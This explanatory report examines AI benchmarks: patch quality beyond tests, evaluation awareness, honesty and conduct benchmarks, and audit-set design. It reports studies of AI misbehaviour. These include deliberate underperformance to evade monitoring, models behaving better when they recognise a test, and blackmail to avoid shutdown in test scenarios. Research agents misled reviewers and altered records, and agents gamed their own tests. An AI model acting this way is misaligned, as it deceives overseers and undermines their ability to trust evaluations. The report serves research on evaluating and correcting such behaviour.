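### From passing tests to useful work

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

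Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even with this correction, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without the correction.

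Some of the rejected patches fixed the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software or didn't fix the problem at all. The score and the quality of the work also improved at different times, so someone who followed only the benchmark would have been wrong about when most of the progress happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of Opus 4's work because many of its additional passes were poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed only three more than Opus 4, but its code was better.

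METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The approval rate seemed to rise more slowly than the benchmark score, by about 10 points a year, but this difference was barely larger than the uncertainty when METR included only models that were the best when released. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so today's models may do considerably better.

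METR and OpenAI found opposite faults in the same benchmark, largely because they examined different samples. OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed and found tests that reject good patches. METR mainly reviewed patches that had passed and found that the tests accept poor ones. METR also had the maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. This is hard to reconcile with the number of defective tests OpenAI found, but the maintainers were strict, and METR's older models failed many fair tasks.

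The gap may help explain why METR found in early 2025 that using AI slowed open-source developers down, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If developers have to rewrite or discard many working patches, they lose some of the time that the AI saves.

Tests cover less of what makes research good than of what makes software good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. But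 the agents' success at engineering, the part of the work most like a coding benchmark, did not extend to the part that depends on judgement.

The same division appears in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which Cooper and colleagues cite as evidence that AI agents have weak judgement. METR argues that agents do best where progress is easy to verify, based partly on its own results on a test called MirrorCode. Epoch AI also thinks AI can complete some programming projects that take people weeks, and points out that such projects have very precise specifications.

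Quick checks help an agent while it works as well as during its training. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If a test can identify a correct solution, ten attempts give the agent a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of success. If the agent can't tell which attempt is correct and picks one at random, its chance stays at 20%. An agent can therefore be excellent at programming and mediocre at assessing research ideas even if its first attempts are equally good at both. A better judge of arguments would narrow this gap, which is one reason to want the skill that LMCA measures, although the agent would also inherit the judge's mistakes.

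### Evidence that broad ability rose too

Models have also improved at many things besides mathematics and coding over the same period, so none of this means that developers merely learned to pass tests in those two subjects. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, leading models had come close to the average person's score on SimpleBench, the test of everyday reasoning. Claude Mythos had scored 80% on a test of keeping track of information in very long texts, where earlier scores had been below 40%. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra leads in computer use, web browsing and professional work as well as in programming and science. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index also rose.

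One exception is a test in which Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Epoch's impression is that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind reasoning about text but is improving quickly.

Most scores rise together and a few lag, as we would expect if there were a strong general capability factor. This pattern suggests that raised scores in mathematics and code are at least some sign of wider progress. But developers were also enlarging their models, improving their data and training on many subjects at the same time, so the improvement in everyday reasoning might have come from training on mathematics or from any of these other changes. Separating them takes controlled experiments like the one with Qwen3-14B, a model far smaller than the ones that now lead these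 benchmarks.

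## Benchmarks of honesty and conduct, where a model may recognise the test

New problems are a good check on a raised mathematics score, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the model recognised a test. Honesty and good conduct are harder to check this way. Their benchmarks measure how a model tends to behave, and a model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in the tests. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness".

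### How recognition lowers a failure rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of a benchmark's items as tests, its measured failure rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. If a later version recognises 90% of the items, the measured rate falls by about two thirds, to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, even though the model still misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real.

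Training against such a benchmark rewards a model both for behaving better and for getting better at recognising the test, which makes this a case of adversarial Goodhart. The developer sees only the combined rate and can't tell from it how much each contributed.

Capability tests have the opposite weakness. Recognising the test doesn't help a model prove a theorem, but the model can fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. This matters for tests of dangerous skills, where a low score is reassuring. It matters less for LMCA, since a model can't match the experts' ratings just by knowing that the test compares its ratings with theirs.

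### The case against current conduct benchmarks

Critics of current conduct benchmarks argue that the short ethical dilemmas they usually pose make it fairly obvious which answer a grader will like, and training rewards models for giving such answers. A high score may then show only that the model can work out what the grader wants. For example, a model might advise a user to report a factory that dumps waste, yet choose the same factory when a company asks it to find the cheapest of 40 suppliers and the violation appears in one column of a spreadsheet. The critics want benchmarks to hide such choices in long, realistic tasks.

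The argument depends on whether models recognise conduct tests and whether recognition changes what they do. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models. They measured how each model's activity differed between prompts announcing a real user and prompts announcing an AI evaluator, then used that difference to classify other prompts. Given one question from an honesty benchmark and one real conversation, the method identified the benchmark question more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% by chance. These figures come from each model's best layer, and at some layers the method did worse than chance. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, so the method may partly detect those differences.

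In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) instead taught a model to signal when it believed it was being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of AI models that add the sign "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's written reasoning, but the model still added the sign. The table compares how often the original model mentioned a test in its reasoning with how often the trained model added the sign.

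| Material | Original model mentioned an intent to evaluate it | Original model mentioned a test question | Trained model added the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.0% | 34.5% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 2.5% | 43.0% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Agentic misalignment (conduct of agents) | 13.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 9.5% | 7.5% | 14.8% |

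The trained model added the sign to nearly every quiz question but to few of the conduct tests, and it marked real conversations more often than harmful requests from a benchmark. It seems to add the sign mostly when a prompt looks like an exam question. The sign probably misses some cases where the model suspects a test, since the original model mentioned an evaluator fairly often in the conduct tests. But the original model also did this in 9.5% of real conversations, so these mentions don't clearly separate the conduct tests from real use. These results come from one fairly small model, and larger models may recognise more tests.

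### Whether recognition changes conduct

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the situation the same. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI did this in their 2025 study of training against scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own aims). According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in the models' written reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions. Covert actions may therefore fall after such training because the model has become more honest, or only because it has become better at spotting tests.

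The same study found that mentions of testing rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no anti-scheming training. This suggests that conduct tests can become less informative even if nobody trains a model to pass them. The rise is not evidence about the side effects of anti-scheming training.

Other models show a similar pattern. Heidari and colleagues tested Olmo3-32B on a set of honesty questions at several stages of its training. The share of answers with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning model, though most of those signs were weak or ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports that awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings.

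Anthropic tested how awareness of being evaluated affects the conduct of Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of that awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result as "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompt instructions, while results on most other tests changed little. Perhaps the model behaves better when it suspects a test, in which case ordinary tests make it look safer than it is. But Anthropic also suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would have the same suspicion in real use, and suppressing it would remove a working safeguard.

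The effect also varies between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study in which adding or removing such thoughts changed the answers of open reasoning models little or not at all. The critics are right that a good score on obvious dilemmas is weak evidence about conduct elsewhere, but the evidence doesn't show that models generally behave well in tests only because they recognise them.

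More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model could therefore reasonably suspect from the task alone that it was being tested, however convincing the details were.

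### Why silence about tests proves little

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying that it has and acting on it. Developers mostly measure whether the model says so, by having a judge model search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Donnelly and colleagues report AI Security Institute results for two versions of Claude that show how misleading this measure can be.

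| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Awareness fell by about four fifths on the first measure but more than tripled on the second. The second measure isn't perfect either, because the question itself may prompt a model to notice what it had missed while working. Still, someone who read only the first row would probably conclude that the newer model's good conduct was easier to trust.

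Outside testers may lack even this measure. *Propensity Inference* (2026) limited its analysis of spontaneous remarks to a few models because companies often gave the testers only summaries of the models' reasoning, or withheld it entirely.

Researchers cannot yet reliably detect a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between their internal measure and what models wrote about the same prompts. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether three families of detection methods, including ten versions of the one Heidari and colleagues used, could predict when the "§" sign would appear. None consistently did better than chance, although the task should have been easy because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

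Companies now report on this problem. OpenAI's system card for Astra separates "metagaming", where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", where it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The distinction matters because a model that thinks about its grader and then does the task properly has not invalidated the test. However, OpenAI measures both from written reasoning, and reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalised. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

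More generally, training that penalises the visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide the signs and continue the misconduct.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

Some honesty benchmarks have a simpler flaw in that they mostly measure knowledge. *Safetywashing* found this for TruthfulQA, and several of the same researchers then built a benchmark to avoid it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes and is meant to convince someone. For example, the American poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020. A model that believes it was 9% and says so is inaccurate but honest, while a model that believes the correct figure and writes a press release putting the rate below 5% is dishonest.

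MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of them held back to detect overfitting. In each, a model first answers under pressure, for instance while playing the spokesperson of an organisation with something to hide. It then answers neutral questions about the same fact several times. If the neutral answers agree, they count as its belief. A judge model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. The results matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

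Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but also to lie more often under pressure (the rank correlation with honesty was −59.9%). General progress had therefore not made models more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before. Among those Ren and colleagues list, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

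A developer could raise a model's score on MASK a lot by training it to be vague under pressure. The honesty score is 100% minus the rate of lying, so evasive answers count in the model's favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model gave explicitly honest answers in more than 46% of cases. This means that Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded the question, refused to answer or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of cases.

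Inconsistency also raises the score, because a model that gives different answers to the neutral questions has no belief to contradict. Larger models were more consistent, so some of the negative correlation may arise because the test can detect their lies more often. Reporting the share of explicitly honest answers next to the score would reveal both shortcuts.

Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making two older Llama models more honest. Telling the models to be honest and truthful raised their scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Training that moved their internal activity closer to what it was when they were told to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. The instruction worked about as well as the training, and the models still lied often with either method.

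Tests of sycophancy have a similar weakness if they reward disagreement. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A model that criticised every idea would rarely flatter anyone, so a sycophancy benchmark needs to include cases where the user is right.

### Training on the test's scenarios or on reasons

Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared several ways of improving a model's score on these tests. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged the results of three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

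| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, the rate surprisingly fell by only a third, even though every example showed an assistant turning down an opportunity much like those in the test. For the third row, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction when generating the answers, for example to think carefully about its role and act openly, and removed the instruction before training. These answers explained why the good action was better, and training on them reduced the rate far more.

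In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. These conversations look quite unlike the test, but they reduced misconduct on it as much as a dataset of test-like dilemmas with 28 times as many tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on good behaviour in test-like dilemmas reduced misconduct on the test but did not improve the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

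The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some support to this. It was trained on similar dilemmas and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better answers. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Training on the unrewritten drafts gave a misalignment rate of 19%, hardly better than no training. Discussing ethics was therefore not enough, and the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once.

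Training on material with no demonstrations of the task also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The material was a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are better evidence of a general change than success on scenarios similar to the test, though Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the audit.

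### An automated search for better conduct

AI agents can now raise scores on conduct benchmarks on their own. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and concealed uncertainty. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature and each other's results, proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

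The score combined three to five benchmarks of the same failure. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, closes 30 of the 60 missing points, or half the gap. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 and the geometric mean is 0.4. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero. Methods that significantly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions did not count.

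For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose between the leading methods, so they tested the winners separately with Petri, in which an AI auditor improvises conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The winning methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation, and they also worked on larger models. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

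The method may generalise well, but its improvements were limited. In the runs that tested parts of the system on sycophancy, the complete version closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on a proposal, and submitted 30 ideas in total for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 scored attempts, which inflates its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human proposal did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Both groups drew on the same published research, so the result suggests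 that the agents didn't need a person to choose their direction, but it doesn't test whether human ideas help.

Monitors confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case noise raised its score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans (some attempts did more than one). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

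In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65% in Petri audits, while the released model reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The search rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness, which ruled out raising the score by making the model better at recognising tests, to the extent that awareness can be measured. But the search also optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

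Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures partly because usable tests for them already existed. They didn't check whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important work that is hard to supervise, where people and AI agents may overlook the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. A fast search helps little with such work because it needs a trustworthy score to optimise.

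### What a low failure rate supports

Claude Opus 4.5 took no misaligned actions in Anthropic's agentic tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee safety in all situations. Even under ideal conditions, a model that passes *n* independent tests without a failure could have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 300 tests, that is 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

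Recognition weakens the evidence further. If the model recognised 45% of the 300 tests, about the rate for Opus 4.6 when asked, and might have behaved differently had it not recognised them, only the other 165 are informative about real use. The upper limit then rises to 1.8%, and nobody can say with confidence which 165 tests to count.

The limit also applies only to situations like those in the tests. Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, then explored a wider range of simulated workplaces. There it found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy, failures that would not have affected a blackmail score.

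Comparing models' misbehaviour rates can be more informative than the rates themselves. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks resemble work that people give these models, so this is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better at that kind of work, as long as it wasn't just better at recognising the simulation or hiding misbehaviour from the monitor. OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

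A high failure rate can also mislead, because a model that takes a test for fiction may look more dangerous than it is in ordinary work. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 may have treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as fictional AIs often do. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Still, a developer can investigate an observed failure by changing the name, setting or stakes, whereas a clean result gives no specific behaviour to investigate.

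## How to design a benchmark that is meant to be optimised

When developers try to raise a benchmark score, the same score guides their training and serves as evidence that the training worked. Most safeguards separate these two uses, so that a model that has learned the benchmark's quirks gets no credit for them on other measures. Each safeguard catches only some failures, and most need expert time, which is already scarce for a benchmark like LMCA.

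### A training set and a private audit set

The simplest safeguard is to divide the items into a target set and an audit set. Developers may train on the target set as they like. The builders keep the audit set private and use it only to check whether a gain also appears on items the developers have never seen. *GIM* (2026), a Meta benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, has 615 public problems and 205 private ones.

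An audit set can expose a model that has memorised the target items or adapted too closely to them. Gains on the target set can be much larger than gains on the audit set. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), AI agents wrote tests for the systems they were building, then kept revising the systems to score better on them. In 86 of 132 builds, they reached a near-perfect score, typically within two or three rounds. Scores on the agents' own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, but scores on the benchmark's held-out test rose by only 3.2. This is an extreme case, because agents that write their own tests can make them too easy.

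For LMCA, the builders should divide the position texts rather than the individual objections. Otherwise a developer could train a model on one objection to a text, and the audit could test it on another objection to the same text. The main drawback is that nobody can learn from the audit items. One expert would need about 67 hours to rate 400 audit items at about ten minutes each, which is typical of the short texts Cooper and colleagues rated.

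An audit set drawn from the same collection shares its quirks, so it wouldn't expose a model that had learned to give lower scores to machine-written prose.

### What 400 audit items can show

Suppose a model gets 60% of the items right in both a target set and an audit set, each with 400 items. After training, it gets 70% on the target set and 64% on the audit set. Chance could explain either the four-point gain on the audit set or the six-point gap between the sets, so these scores are not enough to conclude that four of the ten points carried over to new items and six did not.

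If the items are a random sample, a score of *p* on *n* items has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variance of a difference between independent scores is the sum of their variances, and the standard error is its square root:

- Audit gain: √(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.64 × 0.36/400) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.
- Target gain: √(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/400) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.
- Shortfall of the audit gain: √(0.034² + 0.034²) = 0.048, or 4.8 points.

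The 95% confidence intervals, which extend about two standard errors in each direction, run from −2.7 to 10.7 points for the audit gain and from −3.4 to 15.4 points for the shortfall. The training may therefore have done nothing for new items, or the whole gain may have carried over.

Sets of 1,600 items would halve the standard errors. If the percentages stayed the same, both differences would then be clear, but rating the audit set would take about 267 hours.

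A paired analysis needs far fewer items to detect the same gain. The calculation above treats the scores before and after training as if they came from different items, but both versions of the model answered the same ones. Hard items are hard for both versions, so the uncertainty in the gain depends on how many answers changed. If *b* answers changed from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

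Suppose the audit and target sets have 400 items each. If 36 audit answers improved and 20 got worse, the net gain is 16 items, or 4 points, with a standard error of √(56 − 0.64)/400, or 1.9 points. If 60 target answers improved and 20 got worse, the target gain is 10 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The audit gain is then 6 points short of the target gain, and the standard error of that shortfall is 2.9 points.

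| Difference | Size | Standard error, 400 items, independent | 1,600 items, independent | 400 items, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit gain | 4 points | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Shortfall | 6 points | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

In this example, pairing helps nearly as much as quadrupling both sets and requires no new ratings. It helps less if training changes many answers in both directions. If more than about 66 answers changed, the 4-point audit gain would no longer be clear.

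LMCA's published score is a correlation, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. The builders could instead resample the position texts many times and recompute the difference in score between the two versions each time. Reporting any such uncertainty would improve on common practice, since Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give single figures without confidence intervals.

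### How an audit set wears out

An audit set remains independent only while its results don't influence the model. Even if no item leaks, choosing between versions of a model by their audit scores makes the audit set another target. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the 400 audit items and releases the best one. A single score near 60% has a standard error of 2.4 points. If all 20 versions were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the best score would still be about 4.6 points too high on average, which is more than the audit gain in the example.

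Analysts who repeatedly consult a held-out set can easily overfit to it, a problem well known in statistics. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warned of this and gave a method for reusing a held-out set safely.

Reusing test sets has done surprisingly little damage in ordinary research. Researchers made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that had been in use for years. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), models generally scored lower on the new sets, but those that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. As the paper's title suggests, one reason may be that models resemble each other. If 20 versions get mostly the same items wrong, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so choosing the best one adds less error than in the calculation above.

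AI agents can also reuse a test set without much overfitting, but this depends on their instructions and what they can see. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks while consulting a validation set. Another agent then tried to reproduce each result from the training data and a description of at most 32 or 64 tokens. It largely succeeded, so the original agents' success can't have depended on many details of the validation set.

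The researchers also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. These advantages disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce the results from a short description. This test detected all the exploiting checkpoints and cleared 91% of the honest ones.

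A benchmark's builders could require a similar reproduction before they accept a large gain, though someone would have to pay for the second training run. The reproduction would expose gains that depend on particular items, but it could miss shortcuts that are simple to describe. For example, a second developer could easily reproduce the effect of "Give machine-written prose low ratings" from that description alone.

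Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculate how many items a hidden test set needs, in the worst case, to track the best score reliably when a developer submits *k* models and chooses each using earlier results. With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to log *k*. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log *k*, the required size grows with √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten.

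A leaderboard with one ranking only has to report new records, and most submissions don't set one. If users can weight several criteria as they like, many more submissions are the best under some weighting and have to be reported, and each reported result reveals a little about the hidden items.

Allouah and Duchi demonstrated this with an attack on four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of systems that randomly chose which of two models would answer each question, then used the feedback to combine these systems into a final one by majority vote. They compared feedback on a single overall score with feedback on every task, and in both cases withheld results that didn't improve on earlier ones. With feedback on every task, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% with the single score. It never came first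 on the held-out questions.

The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Few human teams would submit that many models, though an automated search might. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the problem, so nobody yet knows how many times developers could consult a 400-item LMCA audit before its results became unreliable. But reporting results for all seven ratings and every topic would probably make the audit unreliable sooner than reporting a single number.

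Builders can make a benchmark last longer by revealing less about each result. Bertran and colleagues told some agents only whether each model beat the previous best, and these agents did at least as well as those that saw the scores. Limited feedback also lets builders bound the error in the reported score. With 5,000 items and at most 50 queries, the reported score is within 2.4 points of the true score at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence overall. With 400 items, these bounds grow to 8.4 and 16.6 points, so even yes-or-no feedback guarantees little protection for a small audit set.

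Builders can also record every consultation of the audit set. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents a tool that checked submissions against the test answers. It flagged a run as likely score-chasing if the agent used the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat checks came after the agent had edited files without rerunning any code. It flagged 210 of 4,800 runs, and excluding them barely changed the results. The safest arrangement is to consult the audit set once, on a date fixed in advance.

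### Restricted access and fresh items

LMCA's builders also restrict who can see the items, which makes leaks and accidental contamination less likely. In 2025 they had more than 1,000 rated objections and were willing to share about 500. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* states that they would usually consider requests only from people or organisations they knew, or whose work they could assess very easily. These restrictions haven't prevented other research, since *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used 747 of the objections in its tests.

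Restricting access to a benchmark's data disadvantages people the builders can't easily vet. An unknown philosopher who suspected that the ratings reflected one person's taste might not get the data needed to check. Restricted access also does less to keep the questions from AI companies than from the public, because testing a company's model normally means sending the questions to its servers.

New items help when old ones have leaked, been overused or become too easy. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions for this reason, but this only helps once the new questions are in use. On a fixed edition of LiveBench, Allouah and Duchi's attack produced false winners in 88% of trials when it had feedback on every task.

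New questions also make scores harder to compare over time, as the corrections to FrontierMath did. Builders can reduce this problem by running the same models on both the old and new questions. Cooper and colleagues plan to add tests to their index and retire saturated ones, so they would need to run the same models on both versions before anyone could interpret a rise in score from one version to the next.

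Forethought also suggests occasionally changing the evaluation methods. An audit of LMCA might have the model pick the better of two objections one year and write a new objection the next. This should catch a model that has adapted to one format, though Forethought gives no test results. Developers still need a stable training target, so it makes more sense to vary the audit than the target.

### Flip tests

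A flip test presents a case twice, changing only whose interests or views the case favours. Forethought proposes changing the organisation, ideology or client to detect bias towards the model's developer, and changing the user's apparent opinion to detect sycophancy.

For example, a user could ask a model to rate the strength of an argument for stricter AI regulation, saying in one conversation that they wrote it and in another that a political opponent did. If the model rates it 0.7 and then 0.4, something other than the argument has affected the rating. The method doesn't require knowing what rating the argument deserves, so it works even where there is no answer key.

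Forethought reports no results for these tests. The forum post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a related experiment. A model did worse on two-option questions when the user supported a false answer that was easy to justify, even though the user gave no reasons for it.

The two versions in a pair should differ only in ways that don't affect the right answer. For example, an argument that relies on a company's safety record may deserve a different rating when the company changes. A model could also pass by always answering 0.5, as it could on some consistency tests, so a developer would have to raise the model's agreement with experts at the same time.

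The same idea could help with LMCA's best-known shortcut. Builders could write each objection in both an expert's usual style and a typical machine style, keep the reasoning the same, and measure the difference in ratings. The rewording check in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* was similar, but it may have left the relevant stylistic features in place.

### Several raters and a comparison with general progress

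LMCA relies on one main rater, so a model can learn her slips and tastes along with good judgement. The slips are fairly easy to reduce by rechecking. In Cooper and colleagues' validation test, Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After she rechecked most of them, but before she saw anyone else's ratings, the difference was 0.077.

Rechecking the rater's scores can't remove her tastes from them, so the builders also need ratings from other experts. On 209 objections that she and Caspar Oesterheld had both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Once a model agrees with her more closely than a careful colleague does, further gains in its score may come from learning her preferences.

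Additional ratings are probably most valuable in the audit set. If one expert rates the target items and several others rate the audit items, a model that has learned the first expert's tastes should gain less on the audit items than on the target items. Four raters would need about 267 hours to rate 400 objections, not counting any discussion. Averaging their ratings would reduce the effect of individual errors, but not of a bias they all share.

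Builders can also wrongly credit the target for general progress, and adding raters doesn't prevent this. In the audit example, suppose other models whose general scores rose equally gained 3 points on the audit set without training on the target. Training on the target could then explain only about 1 of the 4 points. The general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found makes some such gain likely, so builders need to estimate it. The simplest way is to train a second version of the model without the target data.

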